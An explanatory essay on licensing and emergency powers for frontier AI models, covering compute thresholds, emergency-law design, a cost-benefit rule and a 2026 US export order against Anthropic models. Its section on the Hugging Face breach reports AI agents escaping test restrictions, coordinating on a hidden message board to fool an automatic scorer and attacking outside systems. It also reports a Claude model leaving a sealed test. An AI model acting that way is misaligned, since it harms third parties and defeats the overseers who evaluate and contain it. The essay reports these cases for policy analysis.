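# Emergency powers and licensing for frontier AI: what limits their growth

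## What licensing and emergency powers are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some governments now want the power to block or switch off such models at short notice, and in June 2026 the United States issued an order of that kind against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This power draws on two older legal tools, licensing and emergency powers. Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. An emergency power is authority to act faster or further than ordinary law allows, once someone declares or finds a stated danger. In emergency licensing, an authority uses an emergency power, or a comparably fast procedure, to require permission or suspend it.

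### Licensing and its lighter alternatives

US drug law is a clear example of licensing. Under *§ 355. New drugs* in the US Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. Because the default is prohibition, an official who doesn't act on an application in effect refuses it.

Lighter rules let a developer proceed without first getting permission. Under registration, a developer tells an authority that it exists and what it is building. Under reporting, it also provides information, typically about test results or accidents. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the examples in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), collects confidential accounts of safety incidents, and a report does not by itself ground an aircraft. Liability makes a developer pay later if a court holds it responsible for harm. Recall removes a product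 already on the market.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between these tools. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and a mechanism to make developers comply, such as licensing or a supervisory authority with power to punish violations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is one of the lighter rules. It requires written safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*), but developers do not need the state's permission to release a model.

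Advocates of licensing for AI usually point to industries that already require licences. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe three. The builder of a nuclear plant needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it runs the reactor. A drug company takes a new medicine through laboratory research and clinical trials, submits the results for agency review, and remains under safety monitoring after sales begin. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate to manufacture it. For AI, Mark and Scher consider requiring approval before training, before publishing the model itself, and before giving customers access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

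### How a law identifies a frontier model

A licensing law has to state who needs a licence. Regulators care about capability, but it is hard to write into a statute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. To apply that definition, someone must repeat the comparison as new models appear, and no one can test a model before it exists. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own capability-based definition was too imprecise for regulatory use, and suggested very large training runs as an initial marker.

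Governments have therefore relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports to the government above 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would pass 10^25 in a little under twelve days and 10^26 in about sixteen weeks.

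Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which is a large advantage, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as compute grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would take roughly twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. The paper also notes that regulators rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

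Developers can also build a strong model below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model the developer already has, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers rather than when it learns. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and whatever people can train below the threshold stays harmless.

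Training cost is a second test. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Meanwhile, matching an older model gets cheaper. By 2026, a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. A fixed cost threshold therefore covers more of the leading developers' runs over time, but misses cheaper models that match those it covered a few years earlier.

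The third test, developer revenue, looks at the company rather than the model. SB 53 applies its heavier duties to frontier developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model from those duties.

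These flaws matter far more if crossing the threshold triggers a ban than if it only means filling in a form. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals name a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. With figures that far apart, a prohibition does not seem to have a settled scientific basis. *Beyond Training* treats compute as a useful pre-screen, which seems about right.

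A government in a hurry can avoid the whole problem of definition. It can name one company, or one model, in an order.

### Hosted models and released weights

What such an order can achieve depends on where the model's weights are kept. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model. If the developer keeps them on its own servers and customers reach the model over the internet, the developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

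OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Public authorities still have some recourse, because hosting sites can delist a model. A determined malicious user will find a copy elsewhere, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that delisting is a significant barrier to many casual ones.

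A shutdown power therefore works on hosted models but mostly fails on released ones. Control over released weights has to come before publication to be effective, which is an argument for licensing in advance. Open models also limit how long shutting down a hosted model can keep a capability out of circulation. Both Casper and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than about a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, and nothing restrains the publishers of open weights, a shutdown delays the spread of a capability by months.

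### The parts of an emergency power

Some 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, compared 351 constitutions, current and defunct, and argue that every set of such provisions has to settle the same few questions, at least implicitly. For AI it helps to split their list as follows:

- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power;
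- the decision-maker, who judges whether the trigger exists;
- the permitted measures;
- the duration;
- termination, meaning who can end the power early;
- review, meaning who checks whether the government stays within its limits.

The grounds for declaring an emergency have widened. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency constitutions that listed disaster as a ground rose from 6.9 to 37.6 percent, and the share that listed the vaguer "general danger" rose from 16.7 to 25.7 percent. More of these constitutions also came to let one person, the head of state, declare an emergency (81 percent, up from 59), though more also came to require another body to approve the declaration (56 percent, up from 44).

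The rules for how long an emergency power lasts and how it ends deserve more attention than they usually get, because they determine whether the power continues if nobody acts. In republican Rome, emergency authority expired after six months. Similarly, a modern sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, the power continues until somebody acts to end it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stricter version, in which each extension needs a larger parliamentary majority than the last. In 2017, only 35.9 percent of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and required the legislature to approve extensions, though that was nearly double the share in 1979.

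### Where the law puts these powers

Those figures cover only constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt deliberately leave out powers that legislatures grant by statute, and most of the powers that matter for AI are statutory.

A constitutional state of emergency is the most serious form. It may let a government suspend some rights, concentrate decisions in the executive and even delay elections, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. A statutory emergency also begins with a formal declaration, but an act of parliament creates it and sets its terms. The best-known European example is France's *état d'urgence*, which came from parliament, not the constitution (Horváth 2025, *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*).

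Some ordinary statutes also contain fast procedures that need no declared emergency. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, governs how US federal agencies work. It normally entitles a licence holder to written notice and a chance to comply before an agency moves to suspend the licence, but the agency can skip these steps where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". States have similar rules. For example, the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 24.292* provides for "summary suspension" of a licence when an agency finds that public health, safety or welfare requires emergency action.

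Fast procedures attract much less notice than a declared emergency, and they may lack its safeguards, because there may be no proclamation for a parliament to vote on and no date on which the measure lapses. The International Law Association's committee on human rights in emergencies found that states have taken emergency measures both with and without a formal declaration. Counting only declarations would therefore miss some of these measures, and for AI it could miss most of them. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI, a legal research institute, looked for existing US powers that the government might use on frontier models. It found that the most promising were statutes and regulations on defence production, exports, foreign economic emergencies, federal funding and consumer protection.

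### How a licence becomes an emergency matter: phenformin

A 1977 drug case shows the change from ordinary to emergency licensing. Phenformin, a pill for adult-onset diabetes, could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In October 1976 an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. On 6 May 1977 the FDA began the ordinary procedure for withdrawing approval, with formal hearings due to open in October.

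On 25 July the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Joseph Califano, suspended the drug's approval without waiting for that procedure to finish, and ordered general sales to end within 90 days. The drug statute let him suspend an approval immediately if he found an "imminent hazard to the public health". FDA staff had calculated that between 4 and 60 patients were dying each month, and that the ordinary procedure could take another six to twelve months. Seven doctors and six patients sued.

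In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), the US District Court for the District of Columbia declined to block Califano's suspension, and its reasoning shows how little the ordinary protections limited him. Notice could follow the suspension because the statute required only prompt notice of his action. Califano had applied five criteria of his own instead of the FDA's published regulation defining an imminent hazard, but the judge saw no substantial difference between them and added that the regulation would not necessarily bind the Secretary anyway. The statute also plainly allowed suspension before a hearing.

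The judge also rejected the argument that "imminent" meant a crisis. Serious harm only had to be substantially likely during the time the ordinary procedure would take, so the slower that procedure is, the easier it is to justify bypassing it.

Phenformin was a mild case, because the FDA had held an informal public hearing in May, at which four of the plaintiffs testified, and the 90 days gave patients time to change treatment. The statute required neither the hearing nor the delay. It required the Secretary to make the finding personally and to offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The plaintiffs also got judicial review, but it was slow. They sued on 29 August, and the court ruled on 21 October, two days before general sales were due to end.

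Meanwhile the ordinary procedure continued, and it would end in a decision that the losing side could appeal. The United States has no equivalent procedure for frontier AI. LawAI concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, so there may be no ordinary procedure to replace an emergency order against a model. Which institutions can refuse, narrow or end such a power, and how quickly?

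## The argument from catastrophic risk

The case for a government power to stop AI models has four premises. The worst harms may be irreversible. They may arrive faster than governments can write ordinary rules. No company could pay for them afterwards. And a company that wants to stop can't do much good by stopping alone. Together, these premises support having some means of stopping a model before it does harm. It would take further argument to show that they also support an emergency power, with a hearing only after the order.

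### Irreversible harm

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this premise its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons happened to need scarce materials and large factories. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have built one at home, the threat of punishment would not have saved the world's cities, because a handful of people who didn't fear it would have been enough to destroy them.

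Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing dangerous acts by individuals and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. His remedies include real-time surveillance of everybody, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the dangerous technology appeared. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that surveillance on this scale could serve a despot.

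Advocates of AI licensing have mostly adopted his point about timing but not the surveillance. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that a frontier model can spread quickly, and that people can then get around its safeguards. Not every AI harm is this hard to contain. OpenAI, for example, dealt with its flawed GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version. The argument does apply to released or stolen weights, a pathogen designed with a model's help, and a system that its developer can no longer switch off.

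### Faster than ordinary rule-making

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, centres on speed. Amodei writes that in four years models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass one law. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly and without anyone noticing, so a legislature can't simply time its work to the year it will need a rule.

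Amodei used to draw a different conclusion. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that detailed laws would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, and Anthropic backed transparency laws instead. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) described the same dilemma: premature rules could be badly designed, but a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He wanted companies to try out rough safety commitments and revise them as they learned.

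Amodei says he changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he regards as proof that AI is now a matter of national strategy. He expects biological risks to follow, and perhaps risks from models that act on their own. He therefore proposes testing models as aviation regulators test aircraft, and giving the government power to block or reverse the release of any that fail. This is a substantial request from a developer, and Anthropic was itself subject to a government order in the same month.

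### Damages that nobody could pay

Liability prevents harm by making a company expect to pay for it. But as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a party that can't pay in full has too little reason to take care. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its model might do $5 trillion of damage. Bankruptcy caps the developer's loss at a tenth of the damage, so if it considers only money, it will give the risk a tenth of the weight it deserves.

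Amodei still wants to keep liability. In the second of his essays on slowing AI development, published on 30 November 2026, he argued that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he criticises much else in the essay.

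How much this premise supports depends on the size of the harm. A large developer could pay for much ordinary damage, and a law could require it to carry insurance for more. But compensation does little for people who have been killed, and probably no insurer could cover losses in the trillions.

### Why one company can't stop alone

A company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers and staff to a rival that releases one anyway. The delay then hurts the company, and the public still faces the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a race to the bottom and wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits. He notes that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and need government support. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he goes further in his November essay, arguing that compliance should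 be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

Companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face breach in July. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. But no company has shown that it can keep waiting for a year while its rivals carry on.

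Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that competition always rewards carelessness. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have done worse than careful ones. Their argument seems right for accidents that are visible, limited and easy to trace to one company, but it is less reassuring about a catastrophe that comes without smaller accidents first.

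### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and tried to stop them from reaching the internet or one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Three investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack.

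Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, and the effort did not improve their scores.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In his September essay, Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down; the other is AI's growing role in building its successors. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Another of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, gives a darker personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared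 with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Commenters on her post asked how that would happen, and at least one asked why OpenAI had not simply unplugged the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what it meant. On this evidence, the breach was partly a failure of ordinary security, and a routine inspection might have prevented it without any emergency power.

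The breach is good evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale in ways that their developer neither asked for nor noticed. It is weaker evidence about public releases, because the model mainly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the protections on its public products would have detected the behaviour. The outside investigators did not test whether safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The agreement also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems.

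Amodei's June proposal concerned the power to block deployment, so it would not have covered a model that OpenAI was only testing. By November he had extended the idea to training and internal use.

Anthropic has had a problem similar to OpenAI's. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* recounts how Anthropic's model, Claude, got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the systems of three real companies. The article also cites a *Washington Post* report that militants in Yemen used Claude's coding tools while working on guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many but not all of their requests, and they did not succeed in developing the weapons. These cases make it harder to treat the OpenAI breach as one company's bad luck. None of them was a catastrophe, and we can still only forecast how quickly such behaviour could become one.

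### An expected-loss rule

None of this covers the price of acting. A simple rule puts both sides on one scale. A government should intervene if

p × e × L > C + a × H

where

- p is the chance of a catastrophe if the government does nothing;
- e is the share of that risk that the intervention averts;
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- C is the cost of delay, including benefits that arrive late or never;
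- a is the chance that somebody abuses the power;
- H is the harm from that abuse.

Suppose a government is considering a one-year power to suspend frontier models. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the power would reduce that chance by a fifth, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses. The expected benefit of the power is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion. Delay would cost $5 billion, and a 2 percent chance of abuse that would do $500 billion of harm adds an expected $10 billion, for a total of $15 billion. The expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by $5 billion, so the government should adopt the power.

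It doesn't take much to reverse that answer. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Invented value | The answer reverses if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of catastrophe | 1% | below 0.75% |
| e, share averted | 20% | below 15% |
| L, loss | $10 trillion | below $7.5 trillion |
| C, cost of delay | $5 billion | above $10 billion |
| a, chance of abuse | 2% | above 3% |
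| H, harm from abuse | $500 billion | above $750 billion |

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a quarter of a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to derive a figure from. This is a serious objection to presenting the rule's result as a calculation. But a government that refuses to guess still has to act or not act, and either choice implies a view about the odds. The rule is more useful for showing which disagreement matters than for calculating an answer.

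That will often be e, which gets much less attention than p. Open models follow closely behind the best closed ones, so an order that suspends one hosted model may avert only a few months of harm, plus whatever people prevent by using that time to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences. The same order could avert much more if the danger came from that model acting on its own.

Delay can postpone the benefits of AI as well as reduce revenue. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and his September essay gives this as a reason for urgency about those benefits. Delay may also help a rival country. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei thinks a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian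 states might then build powerful AI first.

Developers and officials both have conflicts of interest when they estimate these risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A developer that already does extensive testing may well find a testing requirement easier to meet than a smaller rival would. Officials would be estimating the chance that they themselves will abuse the power. These conflicts don't prove an estimate wrong, but they are reasons to have someone else check it.

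### When the loss has no limit

Some people regard human extinction as an infinite loss, since it would also remove every future generation. If L is infinite, the left side of the rule is infinite for any p and e above zero. The rule then justifies any power, however slight the suspicion of danger, and supports Bostrom's universal surveillance as strongly as a safety test. No evidence could change this result, which is a good reason to distrust it.

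The abuse of a power can also be a catastrophe. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century didn't last in part because dictators died and their successors relaxed the system, and because freer countries nearby showed people an alternative. Better surveillance and longer-lived dictators could make such a regime more stable, and a world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan guessed at a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He was not estimating the effect of any AI law.

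His scenario still changes the calculation. If lasting tyranny is also an infinite loss, both sides of the rule are infinite and it gives no answer. Finite numbers are more informative. In the invented example, the government had a margin of $5 billion. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, a loss of $10 trillion, that margin disappears once the new power adds a 0.05 percent (one in 2,000) chance of such a tyranny.

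A power to suspend one company's model is far narrower than world government and might add much less risk of tyranny. Advocates can also reply that unregulated AI can itself lead to tyranny. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a government that entrenches itself with automated drones, which would carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. On this view, some of the risk of tyranny belongs on the left side of the rule, among the harms that the power would avert. But whoever decides which models may run also has a say in who gets the strongest AI. Amodei would limit the power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others) and add protections against political favouritism. How much those limits reduce *a* in the rule depends on whether anyone can enforce them against the government.

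### What the critics dispute

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gave feedback on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues and then published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. Strict licensing would therefore restrict who may have a capable model. Large companies and the state would keep full access, everyone else would get less, and people who want power would compete to control those few institutions. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

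Regulating uses works best when someone can identify the user and the harm is small enough to punish afterwards, so this reply depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Dean Ball (2025), who is on Howard's side of the argument about central control, nevertheless argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that rules about use can easily become onerous and that even good ones would not be enough for frontier AI.

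Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the premise about speed. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations have to change how they work before a new capability has large effects. That would leave time to respond. They favour resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, and they warn that confining AI to a few licensed companies would create single points of failure. They also argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI is a normal technology.

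The Hugging Face agents did their damage from inside a developer's own test, so slow adoption across the economy doesn't protect against that kind of accident. Resilience might have helped, since better isolation would probably have contained the agents. The advocates have a stronger answer for biological weapons. Amodei notes that attackers have a large advantage over defenders there, and a society can't patch people the way it patches software.

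Ball accepts much of the danger but rejects the remedy. He agrees that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of capabilities that have only just appeared, but he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. Developers change their models almost weekly, and legal thresholds set before "reasoning" models appeared failed to cover these models, which get much of their ability from extra training late in development. He also objects on grounds of political economy. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by their customers.

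Amodei's June proposal is similar in that it would also allow private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. It differs in that it would be compulsory, would leave the final decision to the government and, since November, would give developers no such protection from lawsuits. Not all other developers want the government to make that decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

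Other critics find all of this too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests and audits would have real force. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In theory, a permanent ban would need no emergency power either.

### Some power to stop a model, or an emergency one

The slowness of Congress is a reason for it to act early and give an agency standing authority, with published standards and technical thresholds that the agency can update. It does not by itself justify letting the agency skip notice, evidence or a hearing, since an agency that already has the authority might hold a hearing in days. Irreversibility, the limits of liability and competitive pressure likewise support a power to refuse permission before harm occurs, which ordinary licensing provides.

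To justify an emergency power, its advocates have to compare it with an ordinary power, not with doing nothing. If the one-year power in the invented example is an emergency power, it yields $20 billion of benefit for $15 billion of cost, a gain of $5 billion. Suppose an ordinary power, which requires a quick hearing before any order, would avert 15 percent of the risk instead of 20, because some harm happens during the hearing. Suppose also that delay costs $4 billion and that the hearing cuts the chance of abuse from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The ordinary power then yields $15 billion of benefit for $6.5 billion of cost. Its gain of $8.5 billion makes it the better choice, even though the emergency power also passes the test.

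A slow hearing can make the emergency power the better choice. With these numbers, that happens when the ordinary power averts less than 11.5 percent of the risk. A slow ordinary procedure also helped justify the phenformin suspension. A government can therefore strengthen its case for emergency action by neglecting the ordinary procedure or never creating one.

Aviation regulation includes both emergency powers and licensing. In March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order. The aircraft already had a certificate based on published standards, so Boeing knew what kind of evidence it needed to return the aircraft to service. The agency lifted the order in November 2020.

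An emergency power is also useful only if officials know about the danger in time. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July. Even under a fast procedure, an order to shut down the agents would have come a week late unless OpenAI had already been required to report what its staff saw in May.

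## Existing emergency authority and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. The United States had no statute written for stopping an AI model, and the department relied instead on one of the older laws that give the president and his departments wide powers over trade and industry. The order lasted 18 days. Two weeks after Anthropic received it, OpenAI held back one of its own models at the government's request.

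### What the law already allowed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which list more than 3,000 controlled items and include rules for unlisted items that the exporter knows are going to a weapons programme or a military use. The regulations also cover transfers within the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national who works there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

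BIS normally adds a control by changing its regulations, which takes time. An "is informed" letter immediately imposes an export-licence requirement on one named company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It keeps the letters private and often follows them with public rules. The company may apply for a licence, but the letter works as a ban until Commerce grants one.

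The export rules generally do not cover software or data that the owner has published without restrictions, so LawAI concludes that they can't ordinarily stop the release of open-source software. This is a large gap because nobody can recall model weights once they are released.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block many dealings with foreigners once he has declared a national emergency. The Treasury has used it to stop American firms from providing some cloud-based services to Russia, so in one respect it suits hosted AI better than the export rules do. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, argues that a model's answers may well qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

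The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Executive Order 14110 relied on it to make developers report their test results. The act also appears to let the president allocate scarce materials and services, and LawAI describes how a government might in theory give AI chips only to companies that meet its conditions, which would amount to a licence to train. LawAI thinks this unlikely because no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, and did not use it to stop production. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any later use of the main powers depends on a further extension.

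Another section of the same act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, which could help companies that want to slow down together. LawAI suggested that such agreements could support a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime" without new legislation. They might also deal with some of the legal difficulties that Amodei sees in an industry agreement on common limits.

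The existing export rules allowed an official to bind a single company in an afternoon, without declaring an emergency or publishing a rule.

### The executive order of 2 June

The government had started to influence releases before it used any of these powers. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems by itself, and it gave the model to 50 organisations so they could fix their software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House then opposed a plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government.

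President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in May at a ceremony with invited technology executives. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics of the draft mostly said it would slow American developers in the race with China. Some had the narrower legal concern that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which developers wait for government approval although no law requires it.

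Twelve days later Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft, before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers therefore can't look up the threshold, but they can ask the government whether their model crosses it.

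Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing by providing that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", which the clause forbids. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

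The clause in Trump's order ruled out licensing only under the new testing scheme. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that other laws give to federal agencies, so Commerce remained free to require a licence under ECRA. The order also says that nobody can enforce it against the government in court.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, the version for the general public, had additional safeguards against misuse. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in the same week that the White House had curbed the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models before release.

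At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

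Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where it sees a risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter's restriction applied to nationals of every country, including allies, and as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a frontier model better, but it does not settle whether a customer who uses the model has received an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House hearing that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

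Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. As a result, the use of an export power also cut off access for Americans. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

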